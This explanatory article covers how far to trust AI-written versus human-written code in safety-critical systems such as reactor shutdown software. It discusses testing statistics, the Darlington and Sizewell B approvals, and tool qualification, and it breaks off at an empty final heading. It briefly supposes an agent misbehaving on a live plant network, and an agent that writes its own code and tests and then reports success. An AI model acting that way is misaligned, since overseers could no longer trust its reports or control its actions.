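# Trust in AI-written and human-written code for safety-critical systems, and the worry about opaque programs

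## What it means to trust code with a safety function

Software has controlled safety equipment in aircraft, trains, medical devices and nuclear plants for decades. People wrote nearly all of it, by hand or with code generators that followed rules people had written. Large language models, the statistical systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such code too. People who approve software whose failure can kill have to decide how far to rely on code written by these models, and whether to rely on it more or less than on human-written code.

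A second worry concerns opaque programs, meaning programs whose behaviour people cannot work out by reading them. This is separate from the worry about AI authorship, though the two are often confused. A language model can write ten lines that any engineer easily understands, and people have written plenty of software that nobody, including its authors, can follow any more.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, also includes major financial loss, which this section leaves aside. A safety function is an action that a system must take to prevent or limit an accident. For example, shutting down a reactor is a safety function, but printing the shift report in the same building is not, even if the same company wrote both programs.

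### A pressure shutdown in ten lines

The other terms are easier to define with an invented example, which is far smaller than real protection software. Four sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and a program reads them every 50 milliseconds. If at least two show a pressure above a set limit, the program shuts the reactor down. The program treats an invalid reading as above the limit. After a shutdown, the reactor stays down until a person resets the system.

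```
shutdown = false                      (once, at start-up)
every 50 milliseconds:
    votes = 0
    for each of the four sensors:
        p = read(sensor)
        if p is invalid or p > LIMIT:
            votes = votes + 1
    if a person has pressed reset: shutdown = false
    if votes >= 2: shutdown = true
    if shutdown: stop_reactor()
```

The two-vote rule is a compromise. A single sensor that wrongly reads high cannot stop the plant, and one stuck at a low reading cannot block a shutdown, because three others remain. Two sensors with invalid readings will stop a healthy reactor, which costs money but hurts nobody. The code handles the reset before the vote, so pressing reset during a real overpressure has no effect.

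The plain-language paragraph is the specification, which sets out what the code must do, and the ten lines are one attempt to meet it. Industrial specifications work the same way but are longer. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) gives an example in the format it uses for code from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. A numbered requirement limits engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, a comment above the function cites that number, and the function compares the speed with both bounds. In safety-critical car software, engineers review every change, trace it to a requirement in this way and check it against coding standards before they commit it (add it to the project's official code).

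A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is wrong behaviour when the code runs. Suppose the shutdown program contains `votes > 2` where the specification calls for at least two. The fault is there from the first day. In an ordinary overpressure, all four sensors go above the limit, the count reaches four and the reactor stops, so a test that raises all four readings together passes. The program fails when two sensors are stuck at a low value and only the other two register the rise, because the count stops at two and the reactor keeps running. The failure is silent, since the program still reads its sensors twenty times a second and reports nothing wrong. All of this is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the line.

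A worse case is a sensor that freezes at a normal, valid reading. The specification has no rule for this, so code that meets the specification exactly will count the frozen sensor as a sign that all is well. Three frozen sensors would disable the shutdown. Comparing the code with the specification cannot reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the specification.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between them

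In plain usage, trust is a person's willingness to rely on something without checking it fully. Trustworthiness is how reliable the thing is, regardless of what anyone believes. People could trust the `votes > 2` program a great deal for years.

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from the intention to rely and from reliance itself, which is behaviour. (The everyday "willingness to rely" is closer to an intention.) The distinction is useful because the attitude and the behaviour don't always match. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there isn't time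 to switch it on. Presumably the reverse also happens, as when an engineer with a deadline approves code that he does not much trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can actually do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust lies above the line and leads to over-reliance, where people rely on automation when they should not. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the line and leads to under-reliance, where people reject automation that would have served them well, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

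Under-reliance is often the safe choice for a new and untested device, but rejecting a piece of code means relying on something else. If an engineer rejects a program and keeps an old one that has more faults, people are less safe.

Lee and See wrote about pilots and plant operators who supervise a machine while it runs. Their account also applies to someone who approves shutdown code, though that person relies on the code in advance and will probably be elsewhere when it has to work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, apply the account to the review of AI-written code, where over-reliance means approving plausible code without enough scrutiny and under-reliance means rejecting a useful change despite sufficient evidence for it.

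Trust can be specific to a function, and Lee and See argue that it should be. It would be reasonable to rely on a model for the program that formats the shift report but refuse its version of the voting logic. Lee and See also group the bases of trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For the pressure shutdown, test results are evidence about performance, and reading the ten lines gives evidence about process. Lee and See hold that trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile. This partly supports the worry about opaque programs, because a reader can get no evidence about process from them and has to rely on performance.

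They also report that people trust engineers largely because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and much less because of anything they know about the individual. So part of the trust in human-written safety code is trust in institutions. A language model has no professional licence that a regulator could revoke, and better test scores do not show whether its maker, its user or the plant can provide a substitute.

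### How a language model produces code

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust by training on huge collections of text and source code. Given a request in plain language, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software around it picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation until the program is complete. The request influences the program because it is part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities, but no step in this loop compares the finished code with the specification.

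A coding agent adds tools to the model. It reads a codebase, changes files and runs tests with little step-by-step direction, and uses the error messages in its next attempt. Rahman and colleagues describe current agents that also open pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Feedback from real tools helps, and one engineer interviewed for *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) had found that a model becomes much better once it has access to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run.

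The same request can yield different code on different runs or from different versions of a model. Sun and Staron treat this as the break with earlier practice in embedded software, the software inside devices such as engine controllers. Fixed requirements and tools used to give auditors a stable path to follow from specification to program, and the model adds a probabilistic step to that path. The point is fair, but a human programmer given the same task on two different days would not write identical code either. Once engineers have settled on a version, its text no longer changes, and it runs as predictably as the same text written by a person.

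### How much code AI now writes

Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on who is counting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Google's own figure was a little over a quarter in late 2024, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field. Both times, Google added that engineers approve the code. The same review reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and three of the four sell AI coding tools.

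Counts by outside researchers are lower. Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of AI in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Their detection methods matched no pull requests in early 2024 and 17% by the second quarter of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues call this figure a minimum. *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that any such count must be a minimum because some agents leave no signature, users can often turn the signature off, and some developers commit agent-written code by hand. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that human and AI-written lines are also mixed within the same files.

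An estimate from a different population suggests that the true share may be well above the floor. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites work by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated from data on 170,000 developers that AI's share of new Python functions by American contributors had reached 29–30% by the end of 2024, well before the current agents.

Other researchers count the projects that have adopted coding agents, including those where an agent wrote very little of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that between 22% and 29% of some 120,000 repositories had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. Among large organisations, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) puts adoption at about 15% in older projects and 60% in newer ones.

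Hardly any of this is safety software, for which there is little evidence. RunSafe Security (2025), which sells protection for embedded systems, surveyed people who build them for critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that more than 80% used AI for tasks such as coding, testing or documentation, and that 83% had put AI-generated code into production, broadly or in limited cases. The reported results do not separate code that performs a safety function from code that draws a menu on the same device. Banning AI tools does not reliably prevent their use either. Black Duck, another vendor, found that a quarter of the organisations it surveyed on embedded software prohibited AI coding assistants, and that three quarters of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. Nearly one in five of the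 surveyed organisations therefore had developers using AI against its rules, and presumably had no good record of where the resulting code went. A record of who or what wrote a piece of code, and how, is called its provenance.

Closer studies show a good deal of caution. Sun and Staron interviewed ten senior engineers at four companies that were still exploring whether AI-assisted development was feasible. One of the companies, a small energy-control firm, used custom agents for unit tests, which check one function at a time. An engineer at a machinery company described the tool as an assistant and said that a developer "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it". In a study by Zinovyeva and colleagues, nine developers at AUMOVIO spent two weeks using an AI assistant on their own production tasks. More of them named the feature that checks code against rules as their most-used than any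 other, and they ran it on human-written code as well. The researchers did not record whether any generated code was committed.

So AI-written code very probably runs in equipment that can hurt people, but none of these studies measured how much of it performs a safety function.

### Three meanings of AI in a power plant

"AI in a power plant" may mean ordinary code that an AI wrote and people then locked against changes. For example, someone asks a model for a ten-line program that shuts down the reactor based on its pressure. Engineers review and test the code, then install a compiled copy in the plant's hardware. After that, no AI runs in the plant. The program follows its source code, which anyone with a copy can read.

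The phrase may also mean a trained neural network that acts as the controller. The network takes four pressure readings and outputs a signal to stop or continue, using thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Engineers can freeze those numbers just as firmly as they froze the ten lines, but they cannot find where the network requires two votes. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, make the same point about modern AI systems in general. They say that the designers do not write the behaviour down as code, and that nobody can yet work it out from the learned numbers.

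It may also mean an AI agent that acts on the live plant, for instance by reading alarms and opening valves, or by rewriting control software while the reactor runs. Advance review can't cover everything such an agent will do, because it generates new commands as it operates.

Evidence about one of these arrangements is often poor evidence about another. If an AI agent misbehaves on a live network, that is a good reason not to let agents control valves, but a weak reason to reject ten lines of frozen code that three engineers have read. Likewise, a mathematical proof about those ten lines is no reason to trust the agent.

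The person approving the frozen shutdown code faces a series of decisions, which would be the same if a human had written it. The first is how often the function may fail. Safety standards express this as a grade, the safety integrity level, and the later decisions depend on it because a demanding grade requires evidence that a modest one does not. The approver then considers how much weight to give the record of the tool that wrote the code, and which errors this kind of author tends to make, so that reviewers know where to look. After the review, the approver can ask for a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and for a comparison with truly independent versions and reviewers. Any part of the program that nobody can read needs its own assessment. Only then can the approver decide how much authority the software gets over the reactor, and who is responsible if the reactor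 does not shut down.

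## Deciding how reliable the code must be, and how human-written reactor software was accepted

Before looking at any code, the approver has to decide how reliable the shutdown function must be, and this doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program. Suppose that the pressure in the invented reactor rises dangerously about once in ten years, and that the regulator will tolerate an overpressure without a shutdown at most once in 10,000 years. The chance that the shutdown function fails when it has to act, called the probability of failure on demand, can then be no more than 1 in 1,000. This limit covers the sensors, the wiring and the shutdown mechanism as well as the program, so the program alone must fail less often than that.

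A program could meet this target by keeping the reactor shut down all the time, so plants also set a limit on unnecessary shutdowns. In Britain, the target is only a minimum. A plant's operator must keep reducing even a tolerable risk until the cost is out of proportion to the gain, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear safety authorities.

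The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment in many industries, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. The level sets the chance of failure per demand for a function that acts only on rare demands, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously, such as the flight controls of an aircraft. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would support a claim just inside each band, at 95% confidence.

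| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

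The pressure shutdown must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. This target is hard for human programmers to meet. Littlewood and colleagues plotted the service record of control and protection software from the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries, and found that most of it fell below SIL 2 and much of it did not reach SIL 1. They add that the plot partly understates the software's reliability, since many of the failures did not affect safety, and partly overstates it, since users do not report every failure.

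### What a run of successful tests supports

A program can have a probability of failure even though the same ten lines, given the same readings at the same moments, will always do the same thing. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the uncertainty arises because nobody can predict the exact state of the plant at the next demand, and nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a fault. If only two sensors register the rise on one demand in 2,000, the faulty `votes > 2` program has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 2,000.

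Engineers can't test every input to a real system. Littlewood and colleagues imagine 50 sensors with 100 possible readings each, which makes 100⁵⁰ combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 10⁹² years.

So testers take a sample. If a program fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance that it survives n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants that chance to be small for any program as bad as the limit, so that such a program rarely gets through. Call the small chance α, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to it, and solve for n:

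```
n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)
```

With α = 0.05 and p = 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,995 demands after rounding up. For p = 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer. "95% confidence" means that a program that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass the whole test only 5% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues use a stricter 99%, which requires about 4,600 demands for 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000.

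Passing the run does not show that the program is free of faults. If the `votes > 2` program fails once in 2,000 demands, it would get through 2,995 demands without failing about 22% of the time. Passing it would in a sense be correct, because it does meet the target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

The formula also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The test demands must resemble real ones in kind and frequency. A simulator that always raised all four readings together would never reveal the error in the `votes > 2` program. A person or another program must also judge each outcome correctly. A judge who works from the specification will miss the problem of frozen sensors, because the specification does not cover it. Finally, the code must not change. If an engineer fixes a fault found in testing, or has a language model rewrite the program, the result is a new program and, strictly,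 the test count restarts at zero.

Testing also takes a long time. Each simulated demand on the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B took about five minutes, according to Littlewood and colleagues. At that pace, 2,995 demands take ten days and 29,956 take more than three months. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take nearly three years on one test rig. Littlewood and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1 in 10,000 and say even that is expensive.

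For a function that works continuously, the same reasoning gives a running time of −ln(α) divided by the failure rate. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. To support that claim at 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

Requirements of this kind prompted two papers that safety engineers still cite. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software with any feasible amount of testing. It also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, do not avoid the need for excessive testing.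 *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the strictest requirements often lie at or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating the reliability is more often the problem than achieving it.

That distinction matters because very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and colleagues mention aircraft software that had run without failure for years in hundreds of planes. But the people who certified it could not have known this in advance, and even a long failure-free record supports only limited claims about future reliability. Suppose someone starts with no opinion and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t / (t + s). A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of a second such year,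 and about a 1% chance of a hundred more. Someone could reasonably start with a more optimistic assumption, but the grounds for it have to come from something other than running time.

### Evidence about how people made the code

Safety standards therefore also require evidence about how the developers worked. IEC 61508 does this for safety equipment in general, IEC 60880 for software in nuclear safety systems and DO-178C for software in aircraft. None of them accepts reliability statistics alone at the highest grades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers found defects,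 on the ground that nobody could place confidence in the results.

The developers have to show instead that they planned the work, traced each requirement to the code and back, followed coding rules, controlled every change and had independent people check the result. For the most critical aircraft software, they must also measure how thoroughly their tests exercised the program's logic. Under the strictest measure, the tests must show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own. In the shutdown program, testing the line `p is invalid or p > LIMIT` this way would need at least a valid low reading, a valid high reading and an invalid one. Measuring coverage is useful, but it gives little information about the failure rate. Tests that produce counts of zero and four exercise `votes > 2` both ways but miss the fault, which a test written from the specification, with exactly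 two high readings, would reveal.

The link between good process and low failure rates is weaker than the standards may suggest. Littlewood and colleagues see a logical case for making developers look harder for faults in more critical software, but they find that nobody can say how much a given step improves reliability or how much is lost by omitting it. Other things being equal, they prefer a proof that a class of failure cannot occur over statistics on how rarely it does, numbers over descriptions, and direct measurements of the software over facts about how it was developed. Evidence about process ranks low on all three counts, yet approvals of human-written code have relied heavily on it.

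For AI-written code, an assessor can still collect most of this evidence, such as whether each requirement has a test and whether each line follows the coding rules. But the evidence about competence presupposes a human author. Asmis, who took part in the Canadian regulator's first approval of reactor shutdown software, says regulators place heavy emphasis on qualified people, along with testing, inspection and standardised processes. Littlewood and colleagues wanted every case for highly reliable software to include a formal analysis of the staff's competence. It would cover training and work records and, if anyone could assess them fairly, traits such as self-discipline and honesty. They valued a good record mainly because it rules out an obvious weakness, and did not think it predicts error-free work.

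A language model has no such record. Its test scores are the nearest equivalent, but they fall under tool qualification, which has its own rules. An approver could instead ask for evidence that the people who specified, reviewed and tested the code are competent. The standards already expect these people to be competent, but their checking would also have to make up for the lack of a trained human author.

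Two other kinds of evidence are also weaker for AI-written code, though less obviously. The first is the record that developers of safety software often have to keep of why they made each design decision. A model can give a plausible reason for any line on request, even if nobody made a decision for that reason. People also write their reasons down afterwards and tidy them up. The second is a team's earlier successes, which may count in favour of its process. Littlewood and colleagues consider this weak evidence even for human teams, because the process has usually changed since. With a language model, the process can change whenever the supplier releases a new version.

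### Darlington: approval held back for an inspection

Canadian regulators had to decide how far to trust human-written shutdown code in the late 1980s, when the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario was nearly ready to start. The station had two independent shutdown systems, which engineers had designed differently so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. For the first time in a Canadian nuclear plant, software made the decision to shut down. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired employee of the station's operator, gives the size of the code as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal.

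The developers were experienced and had already tested the software. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, call the testing surprisingly rigorous but say the requirements documents lacked detail. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never evaluated such a system. It had raised concerns by 1987, and it sought advice from David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on structuring and documenting programs.

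Parnas's plan was to compare a description of what the software should do with a description of what the code did. Ontario Hydro, which owned the station, and the reactor's manufacturer first wrote a mathematically precise account of what each shutdown system should do, in a format based on tables. They drew on the existing documents and their own knowledge of the reactors. Analysts then worked through the code and wrote a table for every subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A separate team compared the two sets of tables.

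The following is a table of this kind for the invented shutdown program. It omits the program's variable `votes` because that is only an intermediate step between the readings and the decision.

| Condition | New value of `shutdown` |
|---|---|
| At least two sensors are invalid or above the limit | true |
| Fewer than two are, and a person has pressed reset | false |
| Fewer than two are, and nobody has pressed reset | unchanged |

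A table written from the faulty program would have "at least three" in its first row, which would clearly not match the required table. At Darlington, the analysts had to examine each mathematical difference further, because some differences had no effect on what the program did. Finally, representatives of the regulator and the companies reviewed the results in a meeting chaired by an independent consultant. In 1991, Parnas, Asmis and Madey set out the approach in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* and argued that this systematic comparison made software acceptable in many safety-critical uses.

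The regulator granted a licence in 1990, with conditions. According to Wassyng and colleagues, it was satisfied that the systems would operate correctly and safely. But it did not believe anyone could judge the safety of a later change without repeating the whole difficult inspection, so it allowed no changes and told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software within a set number of years. Littlewood and colleagues describe the ban on changes as a serious drawback over the life of the plant.

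Wassyng and colleagues say that the inspection was very demanding for both sides and that the delay to a finished power station was extremely costly. They do not say how many faults the inspection found or how many hours it took, and they report the regulator's verdict without a failure probability. They regard the method as a success, though they are hardly neutral, since Wassyng belonged to the team that analysed the code. They acknowledge that its main defect was that the companies had written the software before setting down precisely what it should do, which made the inspection much harder than necessary.

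For the redesign, Ontario Hydro reversed the order. Its engineers wrote the requirements and then the design as tables, and checked the design against the requirements before checking the code against the design. They listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to one part of the program. Every subprogram had to fetch all its inputs first, then calculate, then set its outputs, because any other order made the mathematics harder. The regulator followed the work throughout. At the end it chose a slice of the finished software that the developers could not have predicted and reviewed it from top to bottom, rather than examining everything again.

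Wassyng and colleagues say that coding was a small part of the effort, so a language model that wrote the Darlington programs in an afternoon would have saved little work. Unless someone had first done the slow work on the tables, using the model would also tend to recreate the original problem of a finished and tested program whose requirements were too vague to check it against. But the inspection did not depend on who had written the code, so a team could carry it out today on a program written by a language model.

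### Sizewell B: a modest claim and a simpler backup

Sizewell B, on the English coast, was the first British nuclear station with a computer-based system as its main protection. The American company Westinghouse supplied the system to Nuclear Electric, a state-owned power company. Like the invented example, it had four channels and shut the reactor down on two votes out of four. All four channels ran identical copies of the software, which protected against hardware failures but not against faults in the program. The code was much larger than Darlington's, at about 100,000 lines, most of it in the language PL/M-86.

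The British inspectors withheld their consent from the start. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, a minister said the operator could not load fuel until the inspectors had approved the safety case for the whole protection system. A safety case is the written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough. According to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted three things for the software: a demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product.

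Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into checking the software as Westinghouse had put into developing it, according to Littlewood and colleagues. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this work, a mathematical analysis of the finished source code with a tool called MALPAS. Ward also cites work by two Nuclear Electric staff members on showing that the contents of the equipment's memory chips matched the source code, which matters because the compiler can introduce faults. The engineers then ran the complete system on simulated sensor signals. Littlewood and colleagues report that expert scrutiny was very good at finding faults in code, both at Sizewell and in software experiments, though it would hardly ever catch some kinds. They also report that different ways of reviewing found different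 faults.

After all this work, the safety case required only that the computer system's failure probability be no higher than 1 in 1,000 demands. In 1991 the inspectors had judged that software could support a claim of about 1 in 10,000 at best, and only if the developers met every part of a demanding special procedure. They did not believe that any available technique could demonstrate a probability as low as 1 in 100,000.

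The plant met its overall target with help from a second protection system, made of hard-wired circuits without computers. The safety case required this backup to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the probability allowed for the software. If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on one demand in ten million. But as a minister explained in Hansard (1989), only the computer system was meant to protect against every kind of fault. The backup covered the less rare ones, so the software was the only protection against the rarest. Littlewood and colleagues would not rest the case on independence, since one cause can sometimes make two different systems fail. They put more weight on simplicity, because people can be reasonably confident that a very simple design is free of certain kinds of mistake.

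Several critics thought this was still not good enough. The Independent reported that advisers to the Health and Safety Executive, which the inspectors belonged to, worried that such complex software would contain undetected design faults. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group of safety-critical software specialists, told the newspaper that Nuclear Electric had done a good job but questioned whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric's manager for the system replied that the reactor's safety did not depend on perfect software. According to Hansard (1993), the British Computer Society sent an open letter, and the inspectors answered that they were already dealing with every safety issue in it. Members of the public also wrote in, including about 300 on pre-printed postcards.

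The most technical objection was that the simulated demands were not a random sample of those the plant would really meet, so they could not be used in the formula for n. Some specialists wanted a test run that could be used this way, to give more confidence in the same claim of 1 in 1,000 rather than to support a stronger one. At five minutes a test, the 4,600 demands needed for 99% confidence would have taken about 16 days on one rig, so machine time can't have been the main obstacle. The harder part was presumably building a realistic set of demands and judging every result correctly. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the existing evidence was enough. Littlewood and colleagues found no principle that could settle who was right.

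British practice has since moved closer to the critics' position. EDF Energy (2012), in a safety report on the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, includes statistical testing among the independent checks on software. The regulator, ONR, listed static analysis of the code and the scope of the statistical testing among the matters still to settle. The older kind of check has also continued. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess Hinkley Point C's protection software with MALPAS, the tool used for Sizewell B, and expected the work to be the largest formal proof completed with that tool. The operator needs the assessment before it can load fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

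## Judging the tool that writes the code

Once the target is set, the approver has to judge the tool that produced the program. Safety-critical work has depended on such tools for decades. The engineers at Darlington relied on compilers for their FORTRAN and Pascal. For many aircraft and some nuclear plants, a program also writes the source code.

The best-known program of this kind is KCG, the code generator in a toolset called SCADE. Engineers describe a control system in diagrams or equations, and KCG turns the description into C or Ada code. In *Scade 6*, Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet write that the toolset dates from the mid-1990s, when Airbus and the electrical company Merlin Gerin supported its development, and that the first KCG appeared in 1999. They report that KCG has been used for about a hundred aircraft systems at Level A, the most critical grade of aircraft software, though two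 of the three worked for the company that sells KCG. Other companies have built their own generators. Aviation Today's *Thales develops verifies autocode generator using AdaCore tool* (2017) describes one that produces code for an aircraft system at Level B, one grade lower.

### How code generators earned trust

A SCADE description has exactly one meaning. In that language, the decision at the end of the pressure shutdown could look like this:

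```
shutdown = (votes >= 2) or ((false -> pre shutdown) and not reset)
```

The equation holds in every cycle. `pre shutdown` is the value of `shutdown` from the previous cycle, and `false ->` supplies a value for the first cycle, which has no previous one. So the reactor shuts down if there are two votes and stays down until somebody presses reset.

KCG checks the description before it produces any code. If an engineer left out `false ->`, the first value of `shutdown` would be undefined, and KCG would reject the program. It would also reject an equation without `pre`, because `shutdown` would then depend on itself within a single cycle. But these checks don't show whether two is the right number of votes. If the engineer mistakenly wrote `votes > 2`, KCG would produce C code with the same fault.

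KCG also follows fixed rules, so the same version with the same options always generates the same code from a given description. If someone finds a fault in KCG, engineers can work out which descriptions trigger it and search their past projects for them.

KCG's developers could also show an assessor how it works. Colaço and colleagues describe a program of about 50,000 lines, with a hundred pages of formal rules for the checks and a detailed design of more than a thousand pages. One team built KCG from its specification, and an independent team tested it against the same specification. Colaço and colleagues had no machine-checked proof that KCG always preserves the meaning of its input, and name one as the next step. KCG was therefore accepted on the basis of documents, testing and independent checking, much as human-written reactor software was.

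### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for engineers to skip some check, usually of the tool's output. Texas Instruments explains that DO-178C, IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262 all start with an assessment of which errors a tool could make and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect them. A tool needs no qualification if its errors cannot affect the product, or if later steps would very probably catch them all.

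Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out how this works in aviation. A code generator could insert a fault, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. A checking tool could only miss a fault, but that matters more if engineers use its results as a reason to drop other checks. The required level then depends on how critical the software is. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator, gives these tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

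| Software level | Tool that could insert a fault | Checking tool that replaces other checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

A separate document, DO-330, sets out what the tool's developers must do at each level. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 grew out of the aircraft software standard and that other industries can use it with their own criteria. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, the testing at the strictest levels approaches the testing that Level A software needs.

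KCG falls in IEC 61508's class T3, which is for tools whose output can end up in the running program. The testing company TÜV SÜD (2016) certified KCG 6.6 for use at SIL 3, the grade the pressure shutdown needs. The certificate covered only that version and expired after five years.

Suppose a language model wrote the ten lines of the pressure shutdown. It could insert a fault, such as `votes > 2`, that a later check would have to catch. If the engineers review and test the program as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the model needs no qualification, just as nobody qualifies a human programmer under DO-330. If they skip those checks because the model is usually right, they are treating it as a qualified generator, and somebody has to supply the evidence for that qualification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that code generation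 by a language model would need the strictest category of qualification because the code might contain bugs. This argument holds for a model whose output goes into the plant unchecked, but not for one whose output is fully checked.

A team can easily skip a check without noticing. If the model also writes the tests, and the team shortens its review because the program passes them, the model is being used as a checking tool and needs to be qualified as one unless somebody checks the tests. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how observable that output is. An agent that writes the code, writes the tests and reports success would score badly on autonomy even if each file were easy to read.

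### Trying to qualify a language model

A company that wanted to skip the review would have to qualify the model, and most of what helped KCG is missing.

The input is ordinary language, which can leave choices open. The pressure shutdown specification, for example, is unclear about whether the two high readings must come in the same 50-millisecond cycle. The ten lines reset the count to zero each cycle, so the reactor will not stop if one sensor reads high only in one cycle and another only in the next. A different program could store the first vote for a second and still meet the same specification. An engineer using SCADE would have had to choose between these two behaviors.

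The output also varies from run to run. Trail of Bits, a software security company, points out in its article *Can chatbots craft correct code?* that updates change a model's behaviour even at its least random setting. *Use as Directed?* (2025), a comparison of tools that check research papers, warns that toolmakers may not know when a supplier has updated the underlying model, and advises them to use a stable version they control. A plant could do this by running a downloaded model on its own computers. That would prevent surprise updates, but a fixed model can repeat the same mistake every time and may still produce different code when somebody rewords a request without changing its meaning.

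An assessor can also consider evidence about how the tool works. With KCG, the assessor can trace a behaviour to a written rule. A language model has no written rule for voting logic, and suppliers of commercial models rarely publish the training text. An assessor could test the model on thousands of programming tasks and measure how often it fails, but a 99% success rate would still fall far short of justifying a decision to skip the check on a SIL 3 function.

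Suppliers also replace their models often. EASA's guidance calls for a change impact analysis of each new version of a tool, to work out what the change affects and which checks to repeat. For KCG, engineers can start from a list of changed rules, but retraining a language model may change any of its answers. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that each new version would need a fresh qualification, which is slow and expensive. With a new model every few months, the supplier might well retire a version before anyone finishes qualifying it.

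### Is a language model just another compiler?

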